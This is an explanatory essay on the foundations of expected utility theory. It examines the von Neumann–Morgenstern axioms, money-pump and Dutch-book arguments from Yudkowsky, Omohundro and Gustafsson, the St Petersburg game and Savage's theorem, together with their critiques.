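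Having a direction means being able to rank outcomes from best to worst. Since nobody can pick outcomes directly, it also means being able to rank probability distributions over them. Completeness and transitivity come from this requirement. For independence, Benya imagines a bet on a fair coin. A correct bet on heads wins $10,000, a correct bet on tails wins $100, and a wrong bet gets $1. There is a 3% chance that the organiser has been called away, in which case you will probably get a science fiction book whatever you chose. Betting on heads is better if the game goes ahead and makes no difference if it doesn't, so you should bet on heads.

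One reader replied that you could use Arrow's theorem in the same way to argue for dictatorship. Arrow proved that with at least three options, the only way to combine voters' rankings that meets a short list of attractive conditions is to let one voter decide everything. Most people conclude that we have to give up one of the conditions. The comparison is partly fair, because a proof from attractive axioms can always be a reason to doubt an axiom. But dictatorship is plainly unacceptable and maximising expected utility isn't, so we have less reason to look for an expected utility axiom to reject.

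Benya's argument is most persuasive for transitivity, because an agent with circular preferences really does seem to be going nowhere.

### A small chance of death

Benya makes an exception for continuity, which has consequences that sound absurd. If you prefer $50 to $40, and $40 to dying today, continuity implies that you would accept some small enough chance of death to get $50 instead of $40.

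Benya's reply is that people accept such chances whenever they drive an extra mile to save $10. The risk need only be tiny, and continuity doesn't set its size. Put $40 at 0 and $50 at 1, and suppose someone is indifferent between a certain $40 and getting $50 with a one in ten million chance of death. Then

0 = 0.9999999 × 1 + 0.0000001 × u(death),

so death has a utility of −9,999,999. Continuity only requires that this number be finite.

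The driving example is weaker evidence for continuous preferences than it looks, because people may have no settled preferences about such risks. A reader who discussed Benya's post with a local group argued that people don't have consistent preferences about rare, bad events. Someone might drive the extra mile without a thought but refuse $10 for an explicit bet with the same risk.

An agent that won't accept any chance of death for a small gain has no utility function of the usual kind. Gustafsson's example in *Money-Pump Arguments* is someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but won't accept any risk of death for the second bar. In the construction above, b is two bars, w is death and X is one bar. The person prefers X to M(p) for every p below 1, but prefers b to X. The borderline is therefore at p = 1, but X and M(1) are not tied. If we set u(X) to 1 anyway,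 one bar and two bars get the same utility, although the person prefers two.

Such a person still has a utility function for their main concern, staying alive, and candy only breaks exact ties. Academian points out in *VNM expected utility theory* that Melvin Hausner worked out the general theory, with any number of ranked concerns, in 1952.

Exact ties in expected utility should be rare. With three outcomes, the possible lotteries fill a triangle, and those with a given expected utility lie on a single line across it, so two lotteries picked at random will almost never tie. Walking to the shop for a second candy bar slightly changes your chance of dying today, so someone who always put survival first would hardly ever act on their taste for candy. Even if two options seemed equally safe, Benya argues, they should spend their time estimating the risks more carefully. Academian allows an exception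 for someone bidding on socks in the last seconds of an auction, who has no time to work out which colour is better for their chances of immortality.

Academian concludes that we can keep the continuity axiom by reading "prefers" as "prefers strongly enough to matter in this context". A preference for green socks over red ones counts when the choice is among socks and ice cream, but not when immortality is at stake. This is a sensible way to use the theory, but it makes the axiom true by excluding the preferences that violate it.

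Gustafsson's case for continuity is weaker than his money pumps for the other axioms. Suppose the candy lover has a ticket for two bars that carries a one in a trillion chance of sudden death. They would rather have one bar for certain than this ticket, and they would rather have two bars and be a penny poorer than have just one. By transitivity, they will pay a penny to swap the ticket for two bars with no risk. They would pay the same penny if the chance were one in a trillion trillion, so an exploiter can collect a fixed sum while giving almost nothing in return.

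The argument's weak point is that the victim pays for *almost* nothing, rather than nothing. In an ordinary money pump, the victim ends up with what they started with, minus the money. Here they get a real reduction in their risk of death, which is what they most want. Gustafsson therefore needs the extra principle that a rational agent won't pay a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small change in its prospects. He grants that this may be less plausible than the principle behind ordinary money pumps. If someone objects that life is infinitely more valuable than candy, he answers that they should then pay *any* finite amount for the tiniest improvement in their chances, which seems fanatical. It does, but a person with these preferences could accept that without contradicting themselves.

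### Infinite values and the St Petersburg game

The theorem assigns every outcome a finite utility, so it does not allow an outcome of infinite utility. If one were added, a 90% chance of it and a 1% chance of it would both have infinite expected utility, yet anyone would prefer the 90% chance. Hausner's theory handles this case better because it ranks options first by their chance of the infinitely good outcome.

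Infinity can also come in when every prize is finite. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and you win 2ⁿ units if that takes n tosses. The chance of this is 1/2ⁿ, so the expected winnings are

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which is infinite. It seems that you should pay any finite price to play, but half the time you would win only 2.

If the prizes are in dollars, diminishing returns can solve the problem. For someone whose utility is the logarithm of the prize, the game is worth exactly $4. But if there is no upper limit to how good a prize can be, we can raise the prizes until they are worth 2, 4, 8 and so on in *utility*.

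crazy88 mentions the reply that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't apply here, since it assigns only finite numbers to lotteries. In the version above, which has finitely many outcomes, the game isn't even a lottery. Extending the theory to cover it brings back the trouble with continuity. Suppose you prefer the game to a fixed prize B, and B to a worse prize C. By continuity, a small enough chance of playing, with C otherwise, should be worse than B. But any chance of an infinite expected utility is still infinite, so you would prefer it to B however small it was. If we want to keep continuity for games like this, we have to put a limit on utility.

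crazy88 doubts that a limit is enough, because similar games with a maximum prize still seem overpriced. Suppose no prize can be worth more than 2²⁰ units, or about a million. The first 20 terms of the sum each contribute 1 and all the rest together contribute 1, so the game has an expected utility of 21. A player who paid 21 units would lose out 15 times in 16.

It isn't clear what is wrong with giving up 21 units, though. If these are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, we found them by asking what gambles the player would accept. So a player who finds 21 units too much has different utilities from the ones we assumed. Giving them up looks absurd only if we think of a unit of utility as an amount of something we can understand without knowing how the player feels about gambles.

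### Utility as summary or as desire

Whether utility is such an amount also determines what the theorem can prove. Schwarz sets out the argument for maximising expected utility as follows:

- The preferences of a rational agent satisfy the axioms.
- If an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, there is a function U such that the agent ranks lotteries by their expected U.
- U is the agent's true utility function.
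- So a rational agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility.

On one view, utility just summarises preferences. U is then the true utility function by definition, but "maximise expected utility" only means "have preferences that satisfy the axioms". crazy88 mentions the complaint that this gives no guidance, because agents have to state their preferences between lotteries before anyone can work out their utilities, so they already know which lottery they prefer.

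This goes too far. The job applicant told us her order of preference and one indifference, and from that we worked out which agency she should use. But suppose she then looked at the agencies and preferred the large one. The theorem would show that her preferences were inconsistent, though not whether she should change her mind about the agencies or about the 70%.

On the other view, which Schwarz takes, utility measures how strongly the agent wants something. The rule is then a substantive claim about how desires and beliefs should combine in a choice, but the theorem no longer proves it. Suppose that, in the applicant's strength of desire, the contract is exactly halfway between no job and the permanent post, at 0.5, but she is cautious and won't give up the contract for less than a 70% chance of the post. By strength of desire, both agencies score 0.45, so the rule implies that she should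 be indifferent, but she prefers the small one. She has broken the rule but none of the axioms, because her choices still fit a utility function in which the contract is worth 0.7.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Briggs discusses this gap as the *Reality Condition*, the premise that an agent we can represent as maximising expected utility really does so. Several philosophers reject it, arguing that we can also represent the same agent as having different beliefs and desires and *failing* to maximise expected utility. Defenders can stipulate that having certain utilities just means having the matching preferences, which returns us to the summary view. Or they can look for facts about desire that don't depend on preferences between gambles, but then they have to say what those facts are.

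Schwarz compares von Neumann's method to measuring temperature with mercury. We assume that the agent maximises expected utility, much as we assume that mercury expands with heat, and then infer the agent's desires from its choices. That is a reasonable way to measure something we can't observe directly, but a method that assumes agents maximise expected utility can't provide independent evidence that they do.

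Schwarz raises a further difficulty in a later chapter of *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. A mother has one treat to give to Abbie or Ben, and would rather toss a coin than choose between them, because that is fairer. If she cares about fairness, the outcome "Abbie gets the treat" has to include whether Abbie got it by chance. Measuring the mother's utilities would then require a lottery between "Abbie gets it, but not by chance" and "Ben gets it, but not by chance", which is impossible. She can hardly have a preference about such a lottery, so completeness fails. Schwarz accepts that if agents can care about anything, he must give up both von Neumann's way of defining utility and the argument from the theorem.

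In a blog post, *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?* (2022), Schwarz suggests a way to repair the argument. He starts with an agent that cares only about money, for which all the lotteries make sense. If this agent breaks the axioms, it can end up with an avoidable loss, so it should satisfy them and rank lotteries by the expected value of some function of money. Any general rule for choice must give the same result for this agent, and maximising expected utility is plausibly the simplest rule that does.

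Schwarz offers this tentatively, and the gap remains. An agent could want every dollar exactly as much as the last but rank lotteries by the expected square root of its wealth. It would satisfy all the axioms, so nobody could pump it for money, yet it wouldn't maximise the expected strength of its desires. Schwarz hopes that for such a simple agent, the function we find from its preferences is the right measure of its desires, but that is the premise in dispute.

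### The long run

Another argument for the rule doesn't use the axioms. Suppose a bet costs £0.40 and pays £1 if a fair coin lands heads, so the average gain is £0.10. Someone who keeps taking it fails to make a profit only if 40% or fewer of the tosses land heads. The chance of that is about 38% after ten tosses, 3% after 100 and less than one in a million after 1,000. By the law of large numbers, average winnings are very likely to be close to the expected value after many bets. Schwarz notes that the decisions needn't be identical, as long as they are independent and the probabilities and utilities aren't too extreme.

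If utility measures strength of desire, you have some reason to maximise its expected value, because over many choices you will probably get more of what you want. But people choose a career or a spouse only a few times, and it isn't obvious why the results of a thousand marriages should matter to someone considering one. Briggs adds that real choices often aren't independent. If a course of antibiotics fails, the next course is more likely to fail too, because the bacteria may have become resistant. The values of prizes don't simply add up either, since winning $10 million over ten games isn't worth ten times as much as winning $1 million in one.

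It also matters whether losses carry over. Schwarz imagines startups that each have a 20% chance of paying back ten times the investment and otherwise pay nothing. An investor who gets £100,000 a year for ten years will have £1 million if she banks it all. If she instead puts each year's money into a new startup and sets aside any winnings, a single success would match that, and she has an 89% chance of at least one. But if she stakes everything she has each year, she will almost certainly go bankrupt, like a gambler who keeps betting double or nothing. If her utility is proportional to money, expected utility theory recommends the startups in both cases.

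Even under ideal conditions, a good long-run result is very probable but not certain. To derive a rule for choosing from this, we have to assume that a very high chance of doing better is worth a very small chance of doing worse. People who doubt the rule usually accept that assumption for a thousand small bets, but this doesn't settle what they should do when there is only one bet.

### Decisions and welfare

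Academian warns against treating von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities as a measure of how well someone's life is going. A bolder candidate might enjoy the contract just as much as the job applicant would, but be willing to give it up for a 50% chance of the permanent post. The contract would then have a utility of 0.5 for the bolder candidate and 0.7 for the applicant, only because their attitudes to risk differ.

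Academian also thinks it makes no sense to talk about sacrificing your own utility for others. Someone who prefers to give gets higher utility by giving, even though they sacrifice welfare.

Adding up utilities across people still has a use. Suppose a group has to decide which charity to support, and each member gives every option a number. To stop anyone from dominating by naming huge numbers, the group could rescale each member's numbers to have the same average and spread over time, then pick the option with the highest total. Academian argues that this shares out *power* over the decision rather than well-being, since a member who cares only about a distant charity could get their way without being any better off.

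## The coherence case: inconsistent preferences waste what you want

The first argument for expected utility that newcomers to LessWrong usually meet is that if your preferences are inconsistent in certain ways, you will sometimes give up something you want and get nothing for it. Yudkowsky builds *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* around this idea and credits one version of it to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro.

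Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, observed that von Neumann and his successors began with a list of rules that they thought a rational agent must accept. An AI with a complicated history might not follow any such list. Omohundro thought it more convincing to show that breaking a rule has a cost, so he replaced the axioms with "vulnerabilities", which are ways of using up resources with no benefit from the agent's own point of view. His simplest case is an agent that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. It will drive from one city to the next, spending time and energy, and end up where it began. (In later retellings the cities vary and the driving becomes taxi rides.)

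Philosophers had known arguments of this kind for half a century. Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published one in 1955, and Gustafsson opens *Money-Pump Arguments* with a version of their example. An academic has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. He prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 because the pay is much better. He prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship because the title is better and the pay only slightly worse. For the same reason, he prefers the full professorship to the associate professorship. The dean charges him $20 for each change of contract, so after three changes he has his first offer back and is $60 poorer.

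The academic chooses by prestige when the salaries are close and by salary when they are far apart, which seems reasonable until he compares all three posts.

### One round of the pizza cycle

Yudkowsky's pizza eater, whose preferences run in a circle, is about to get a slice of mushroom pizza when someone makes them three offers in a row:

| Offer | Why they accept | Slice they now have | Total paid |
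|---|---|---|---|
| Pineapple instead of mushrooms, for a penny | They prefer pineapple to mushrooms | Pineapple | 1 cent |
| Onions instead of pineapple, free | They prefer onions to pineapple | Onion | 1 cent |
| Mushrooms instead of onions, free | They prefer mushrooms to onions | Mushroom | 1 cent |

Refusing all three offers would have saved the penny.

Only one of the swaps costs a penny, so only one of the preferences has to be worth that much. If a penny still seems too much to pay for a topping, Yudkowsky suggests imagining a stronger preference, such as not wanting your house to burn down. Gustafsson assumes more generally that anyone who strictly prefers X to Y would still prefer X if they had to pay a small enough amount for it. Without this assumption, people with circular preferences could avoid losing money by never paying for a swap.

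Yudkowsky says in a note that the penny can stand for the time spent moving slices around, which nobody gets back. This answers another possible objection, that the penny isn't wasted because someone else now has it. Omohundro's driver also loses time and fuel without anyone trying to cheat them.

Arbital's *Coherence theorems* describes the general pattern in which an agent's beliefs or behaviour must be consistent in some respect, or the agent will suffer some penalty. If an agent's probabilities don't fit together, for example, the penalty is a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens.

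### A price for a life

Circular preferences are the simplest case. People can also waste what they want when they divide a limited budget between several good things.

Robert, the hospital administrator in Yudkowsky's essay, comes from an experiment published in 2000. The subjects read that he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old called Johnny, or on equipment and salaries. Most of them were angry with Robert for even considering the question. But equipment saves lives too. Yudkowsky gives Robert a budget of $100 million and a long list of options, including these:

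| Option | Cost | Lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training nurses to insert central lines hygienically | $10,000 | 100 | $100 |
| A dialysis machine | $100,000 | 3 | About $33,000 |
| Johnny's liver | $1,000,000 | 1 | $1,000,000 |

Suppose Robert buys the liver and turns down ten dialysis machines. By moving the same million dollars, he could have saved 30 people instead of one. As long as he is paying more per life for something he bought than he would have paid for something he rejected, he can save more people by switching. Once no such switch is left, some price per life separates what he bought from what he rejected. (As the earlier example of the $6 million programme showed, this works only if the options are small compared with the budget.)

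If Robert funds everything that costs up to $500,000 per life saved and nothing that costs over $600,000, any price in between fits his decisions, even if he never thinks of one. Each dollar matters to him because it could help save someone else, so he needn't care about money for its own sake.

He might not count all lives equally. Suppose he values a ten-year-old's life five times as much as a seventy-year-old's. He will then save two children with money that could have saved eight old people, so he is no longer trying to save as many lives as possible. But he can still be wasteful. If he gives up eight old people to save two children, and then twice gives up a child to save two old people, he saves the same number of children and four fewer old people than if he had made the opposite choice each time.

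### Alice's fruit

Yudkowsky switches to fruit at this point because it is less distracting. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange, and makes three trades:

| Trade | Apples | Oranges | What she has afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 apples for 2 oranges | −8 | +2 | 0 apples, 3 oranges |
| 1 orange for 2 apples | +2 | −1 | 2 apples, 2 oranges |
| 1 orange for 3 apples | +3 | −1 | 5 apples, 1 orange |
| Total | −3 | 0 | |

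She ends up with 3 fewer apples. If she wants apples at all, she would have done better not to trade, however much she likes oranges.

We can write the trades as vectors, with apples first: (−8, 2), (2, −1) and (3, −1). Now let a be the price of an apple and o the price of an orange, both above zero. A trade is acceptable at these prices if what Alice gets is worth at least as much as what she gives:

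- −8a + 2o ≥ 0, so o ≥ 4a
- 2a − o ≥ 0, so o ≤ 2a
- 3a − o ≥ 0, so o ≤ 3a

An orange can't be worth at least four apples and also at most two, so no prices make all three trades acceptable.

Alice's loss and her lack of consistent prices go together. For any finite list of trades, with any number of goods, exactly one of the following is true:

- There are positive prices at which every trade on the list is acceptable.
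- Some combination of the trades, repeating or dividing them as necessary, leaves the agent with less of at least one good and no more of any other.

If every trade is acceptable at a single set of prices, then no trade, and so no combination of trades, lowers the total value of what Alice has at those prices. Having less of one fruit and no more of the other would lower that value, so no combination of these trades can leave her in that position.

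We can see why one of them must be true by plotting every overall change Alice could reach by repeating and dividing her trades, with apples on the horizontal axis and oranges on the vertical. These points fill a wedge with its tip at zero. The pure losses, where she has less of something and no more of anything, fill the lower left quarter of the graph. If the wedge and the quarter touch only at zero, we can draw a straight line between them, and its slope gives the price of an apple in oranges. If they share any other point, some combination of trades gives Alice a pure loss. With three goods the line becomes a plane, and the same argument works for any number of goods.

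Alice's wedge covers the whole quarter, so her trades could also leave her with less of each fruit. If she made the first trade twice and the last one five times, she would have one apple and one orange fewer than she started with.

When consistent relative values exist, they can cover many goods at once. Yudkowsky supposes that Alice values an orange at 2 apples, a plum at half an apple and a strawberry at a tenth of an apple. This would explain why she gives 4 strawberries for a plum but won't give 40 strawberries for an orange and an apple. We could express all these values in apples or an invented unit, and call the result her utility function.

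### When inconsistent prices waste nothing

A combination of trades that wastes fruit may not be one that Alice actually makes. Suppose she is offered only the 8 apples for 2 oranges and the 3 apples for an orange, once each, and accepts both. No prices fit, because an orange would have to be worth at least four apples and at most three. Yet she could have finished in only four ways, depending on which offers she accepted:

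- 8 apples and 1 orange
- 0 apples and 3 oranges
- 11 apples and 0 oranges
- 3 apples and 2 oranges, which is what she gets

None of these has at least as much of both fruits as another, so Alice hasn't wasted anything. Yudkowsky claims that if no prices fit her trades, she could have rearranged them to get more fruit, but here that is true only if she can divide the trades. She would waste fruit if she gave another orange for 3 apples, because she would end up with 6 apples and 1 orange after starting with 8 and 1.

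She might well refuse to do that, because the value of a fruit can depend on how many she already has. Suppose her first orange is worth 4 units of utility to her, her second 3 and her third 2, while her first three apples are worth 1 each and any further apple only 0.2. She starts with 8 units of utility, has 9 after the first trade and 10 after the second. Repeating the second trade would leave her with 7.6, so she refuses. She has a valid utility function, even though an orange isn't always worth the same number of apples to her.

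Fixed exchange rates suit an agent like the original Robert, who cares as much about the hundredth life as the first, or someone whose trades are too small to change what they want. For everyone else, consistency only requires that they never accept a series of trades that leaves them with less of something and no more of anything else. Alice's original three trades fail even this weaker requirement. Each trade would have to give her at least as much utility as she had before, so she would have to like 5 apples and 1 orange at least as much as 8 apples and 1 orange.

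### Indifference and the coffee drinker

The pizza argument rules out circles of strict preference, but transitivity requires more than that. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can tell one from three and prefers three. If they care only about taste, they are indifferent between the amounts in each of the first two pairs. These preferences violate transitivity, but nobody can be sure of taking the drinker's money by offering free swaps, because the drinker may refuse a swap they don't prefer.

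Gustafsson's solution is to add small costs that break the ties. With some sample prices, the drinker prefers:

- three lumps for 2 cents to one lump for nothing, because it tastes better
- one lump for nothing to two lumps for 1 cent, because it tastes the same and is cheaper
- two lumps for 1 cent to three lumps for 2 cents, for the same reason

This is a circle of strict preferences, just like the pizza toppings.

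Gustafsson admits that the step assumes part of what he wants to prove, because it requires any cost, however small, to break a tie. Someone who can't choose between free trips to Austin and Boston might still be unable to choose if Boston cost a dollar. He thinks such a person has a preferential gap, which has to be addressed with a different money pump, the one for completeness.

He also has a way of deriving the circle from gambles, without any costs. Let a die decide how many lumps the drinker gets:

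| | Roll of 1 or 2 | Roll of 3 or 4 | Roll of 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble X | One lump | Two lumps | Three lumps |
| Gamble Y | Two lumps | Three lumps | One lump |
| Gamble Z | Three lumps | One lump | Two lumps |

X is better than Y on a 5 or 6, and the drinker can't taste the difference on any other roll, so they should prefer X to Y. In the same way, they should prefer Y to Z because of rolls of 3 or 4, and Z to X because of rolls of 1 or 2. This is odd, since all three gambles give the same chance of each cup. The only assumption is that one gamble is better than another if it is no worse on any roll and better on some.

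### Looking ahead

The pizza eater loses a penny by taking each offer as it comes. If they knew about all three in advance, they could work backwards. They would accept the last offer, because they prefer mushrooms to onions, so accepting the second offer would lead to mushrooms. Refusing the second would leave them with pineapple, which they prefer to mushrooms. They would therefore take the first offer and refuse the second, paying a penny for pineapple instead of mushrooms, which is a trade they wanted.

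A trader who knows more than you do can take your money even if your preferences are fine, so a convincing money pump has to work on someone who knows what is coming. Gustafsson's *Upfront Money Pump* does. Suppose the pizza eater starts with an onion slice and knows that they will get these offers, in this order, until they accept one:

1. Pay a penny and keep the onion slice.
2. Swap the onion slice for pineapple.
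3. Swap the onion slice for mushrooms.

They would accept the third offer, because they prefer mushrooms to onions. Refusing the second offer would therefore leave them with mushrooms, so they would accept it, because they prefer pineapple. The first offer is then a choice between paying a penny for onions and getting pineapple. They prefer onions by more than a penny, so they pay. If they had refused all three offers, they would have kept the onion slice for free.

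The victim pays because they look ahead. If their preferences don't change when they have a little more or less money, Gustafsson can lengthen the series of offers until they pay over $1 million. In another version, the victim has to trust themselves to choose sensibly even after making a mistake. This design avoids that problem because the sensible choice is always to accept, which ends the series.

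The pizza eater could escape by deciding at the start to refuse every offer and sticking to that plan. Gustafsson objects that they would have to turn down the mushrooms at the end while still preferring them to onions, which he considers irrational. If the decision changes what they prefer, they have escaped only by giving up their circular preferences, which supports his argument. *On Money-Pump Arguments*, a critical response to the book, rejects his assumption that a rational choice depends only on what can still happen from that point on. If it can be rational to stick to a plan, someone with circular preferences needn't lose anything, because the loss occurs only if they also decide afresh at every step.

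Nobody is likely to meet a trader who makes this exact series of offers. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith mentions the blogger Scott Alexander's joke that you should just walk out of thought experiments that show you have intransitive preferences. Gustafsson thinks the odds of meeting such a trader are irrelevant, because whether you are rational shouldn't depend on which situations you happen to face. That is a fair point about rationality, but someone deciding whether to change their preferences has good reason to care about the odds. Walking out is also harder when there is no trader, as with a bird Omohundro describes, which attacked its reflection in a car bumper for hours and came back every day for a month.

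### Whose loss is it?

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, has questioned whether the person with circular preferences should regret losing the penny. They saw each swap as an improvement. Grace asks why they should change their preferences because of the lost penny and ignore the improvements.

Grace thinks one inconsistency can lead to many others. Suppose someone is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. They would be willing to swap $2 for an apple and then the apple for $1, which leaves them a dollar poorer. They would be equally willing to do the reverse. By repeating these swaps they could reach any amount of money, so they seem implicitly indifferent between all amounts. Such a person has as much reason to become less consistent as to become more so. Grace compares this to logic, where anything follows from a contradiction.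 But she notes that slightly inconsistent people don't seem indifferent between everything, and she would like to know why.

The best reply appeals to the person's own preference when they compare the beginning and the end directly. They would rather have a mushroom slice and a penny than the same slice without the penny, and the argument needs no other preference. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, counts a system as exploited only if it loses resources with no compensating benefit "according to its own values".

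To claim that the swaps made up for the penny, the person would have to reason that the last slice was better than the onion slice, the onion slice was better than the pineapple, and the pineapple was better than the first slice, so the last was better than the first. That inference requires transitivity, which their preferences violate. Similarly, in the case of the apples and dollars, a chain of indifferences implies indifference between $1 and $2 only if indifference is transitive, and the person clearly prefers $2. This would also explain why slightly inconsistent people don't feel indifferent between everything.

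This kind of waste is easier to see when the conflicting preferences belong to different people. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* describes a company that keeps rotating between three chief executives. One week it tries to expand into textiles, and the next it tries to cut everything outside its main business. Each decision makes sense to whoever is in charge, but the company wastes a lot of effort starting projects and then stopping them.

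The reply doesn't work against someone who values the swaps themselves. *On Money-Pump Arguments* suggests that a traveller who keeps going round three cities may want the journey rather than any particular city, in which case the fare was well spent. Gustafsson answers that if people could distinguish outcomes however they liked, no series of choices would count as irrational. He therefore treats two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. Enjoying a journey would surely pass that test, but he thinks caring for its own sake about having been money-pumped would not. To apply the test, we have to judge which preferences are reasonable, so the argument relies on more than the agent's own preferences.

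## Where the probabilities come from

The pizza eater and the fruit trader always know what they will get. Real people usually don't, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem applies only once every outcome has a probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a mountaineer deciding whether to attempt a dangerous summit, where the outcome depends on the weather. She may have good statistics for the region, but she still has to judge how carefully they were collected and whether they apply today.

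In a review comment on *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, a LessWrong reader argues that criticising the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is the wrong way to attack Yudkowsky's essay. The reviewer says that the theorems that matter most derive probabilities from the agent's behaviour rather than taking them as given. Their conclusion is roughly that an agent either acts as if it maximised expected utility under some set of probabilities or wastes resources.

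If that is right, it explains why an agent needs probabilities at all, which von Neumann and Morgenstern never tried to do. But each of these theorems has its own assumptions.

### A coin with 130% to share out

Yudkowsky imagines someone who gives a coin a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. Any textbook forbids this, but he wants a reason that doesn't depend on textbooks. So he offers a trade. The person gives up one apple, and gets 0.8 apples if the coin lands heads and 0.8 apples if it lands tails. By their own reckoning, the offer is worth

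0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples,

so they accept, and end up with 0.8 apples instead of 1.

Probabilities that add up to less than 1 also lead to bad trading decisions. Someone whose probabilities total 0.9 values a guaranteed 1.1 apples at 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99, so they won't give up one apple for them. In general, someone whose probabilities add up to s values a guaranteed x apples at s × x, so they will misjudge some offer unless s is exactly 1.

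They could notice that the coin makes no difference and turn down the 0.8 apples. But then they value the same offer at 0.8 apples when they think of it as a sure thing and at 1.04 when they think of it as a bet. This is inconsistent even if nobody ever makes the offer.

Yudkowsky acknowledges that the argument assumes the person already multiplies the utility of each outcome by some number and adds up the results. The trade shows that these numbers should total 1, but not that a sensible person must use such numbers.

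crazy88 gives the same argument with money. If you are 55% confident that an Indian athlete will win gold at the next Olympics and 52% confident that none will, you should be willing to pay $0.55 for a $1 bet on the first and $0.52 for a $1 bet on the second. You will have paid $1.07 for a certain $1. The two bets together are a Dutch book.

### Three tickets on one match

Dutch books can also show how probabilities should combine. Yudkowsky's example uses two events, Q and P. Let Q be that a team's best striker plays on Saturday, and P that the team wins. A bookmaker will buy or sell any number of these tickets, each of which pays $1:

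- For $0.60, a ticket that pays if the striker plays.
- For $0.70, a ticket that pays if the team wins with the striker playing. If he doesn't play, the buyer gets a refund.
- For $0.20, a ticket that pays if the striker plays and the team wins, with no refund.

The $0.70 is the bookmaker's probability of P *given* Q, the chance of a win if the striker plays. A 60% chance that he plays and a 70% chance of winning if he does make a 42% chance of both, so the last ticket should cost $0.42. A trader who spots this sells the bookmaker ten of each of the expensive tickets and buys ten of the cheap one. The bookmaker's results are:

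| | Striker doesn't play | Striker plays, no win | Striker plays, win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys ten tickets on Q for $6 | −$6 | +$4 | +$4 |
| Buys ten tickets on P given Q for $7 | $0 (refund) | −$7 | +$3 |
| Sells ten tickets on both for $2 | +$2 | +$2 | −$8 |
| Total | −$4 | −$1 | −$1 |

Yudkowsky leaves the general proof to the reader. It is short if we choose the right number of tickets. Let q, c and b be the prices in dollars of a ticket on Q, a ticket on P given Q, and a ticket on both P and Q. The bookmaker buys c tickets on Q and one ticket on P given Q, and sells one ticket on both P and Q.

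- If the striker doesn't play, the bookmaker loses the cq they paid for the tickets on Q, gets a refund on the conditional ticket and keeps b. The total is b − cq.
- If he plays and the team doesn't win, the tickets on Q pay c, which exactly covers the price of the losing conditional ticket. The total is again b − cq.
- If he plays and the team wins, the conditional ticket also pays $1, but the bookmaker owes $1 on the ticket they sold. The total is still b − cq.

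So if b is less than cq, the bookmaker is certain to lose money. If b is more than cq, the trader reverses every trade, and the bookmaker loses again. The only safe price is b = cq, which is the usual rule for the probability that two things both happen. With the prices above, seven tickets on Q and ten of each of the others would cost the bookmaker $2.20 in every case.

### Buying and selling at one price

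No real bookmaker would buy and sell a bet at the same price. Yudkowsky raises this objection himself, and also asks why anyone should value a gain of $1 exactly as much as they mind a loss of $1. He adds in a note that buying and selling at the same price would be unwise, because the other side may know something you don't. For example, a stranger who is keen to buy your tickets on the striker may have just seen him training.

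His reply is that a Dutch book is shorthand for a longer argument that assumes only that you prefer more apples to fewer. This deals with the complaint about money, since we can make the stakes small or pay in something else. It is less convincing about the assumption that a person has a single price for both buying and selling a bet. Suppose someone will pay at most $0.40 for a $1 ticket on heads and won't sell one for less than $0.60, and has the same two prices for tails. If they buy both tickets, they pay at most $0.80 and collect $1. If they sell both, they receive at least $1.20 and pay out $1. Nobody can make a Dutch book against them, yet they have no single probability for heads.

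The trade with apples doesn't help here, because it assumes a single number for each side of the coin. If you offer this person a ticket for $0.50, they will neither buy nor sell, and they still won't if you change the price by a cent. They have a preferential gap between betting and not betting, so requiring them to name one price amounts to requiring that their preferences be complete.

We can also learn less from Dutch books about how beliefs should change. Suppose the bookmaker prices conditional tickets at $0.70, but would drop the price of a ticket on a win to $0.50 on hearing that the striker will play. A trader who knows this can sell the bookmaker a conditional ticket for $0.70 and buy it back for $0.50 after the news. The bookmaker loses $0.20 if the striker plays and nothing if he doesn't. If the trader also sells the bookmaker a fifth of a ticket on the striker playing for $0.12,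 the bookmaker loses $0.12 either way.

But the trader has to know beforehand how the bookmaker will change their mind. The reviewer of Yudkowsky's essay points out that a bookmaker with private information will sometimes change the odds for reasons outsiders can't see, without wasting anything. The reviewer thinks these arguments make a decent case for having consistent probabilities at any one time, but a much weaker case for any rule about updating them.

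### Savage's theorem

The statistician Leonard Savage derived probabilities and utilities together in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He defined an act as a function from states of the world to outcomes, like a row of the fire-insurance table, and did not assign probabilities to the states in advance. He assumed that the agent has preferences between all possible acts.

Savage finds out what someone believes by keeping the prize the same and changing the event that wins it. crazy88 borrows an example from Peterson's textbook in which Caroline chooses between winning a sports car if a coin lands heads and winning it if the coin doesn't. If she prefers to bet on heads, she must think heads more likely, assuming that she wants the car and doesn't otherwise care how the coin lands.

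We can turn comparisons into numbers by tossing a coin many times. Suppose we want Caroline's probability of rain tomorrow. Ten tosses can come out in 1,024 sequences, and she is equally happy to bet on any of them. She would rather win the car if it rains than if one of 307 listed sequences comes up, but with 308 on the list she would rather bet on the coin. Her probability of rain is then between 307/1,024 and 308/1,024, or about 0.30. More tosses would give a more precise figure.

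Asking what she would pay for a bet is a quicker way to find her probabilities, but it works only if every dollar is worth the same to her. In that case, if she would pay at most $1,000 for a gamble that gives her $20,000 if someone steals her car this year, her probability of theft would be 0.05. If she instead chooses between bets that all have the same prize, such as a new car, it doesn't matter how much she wants it. Once we have her probabilities, every act is a lottery, and we can find her utilities as von Neumann and Morgenstern did.

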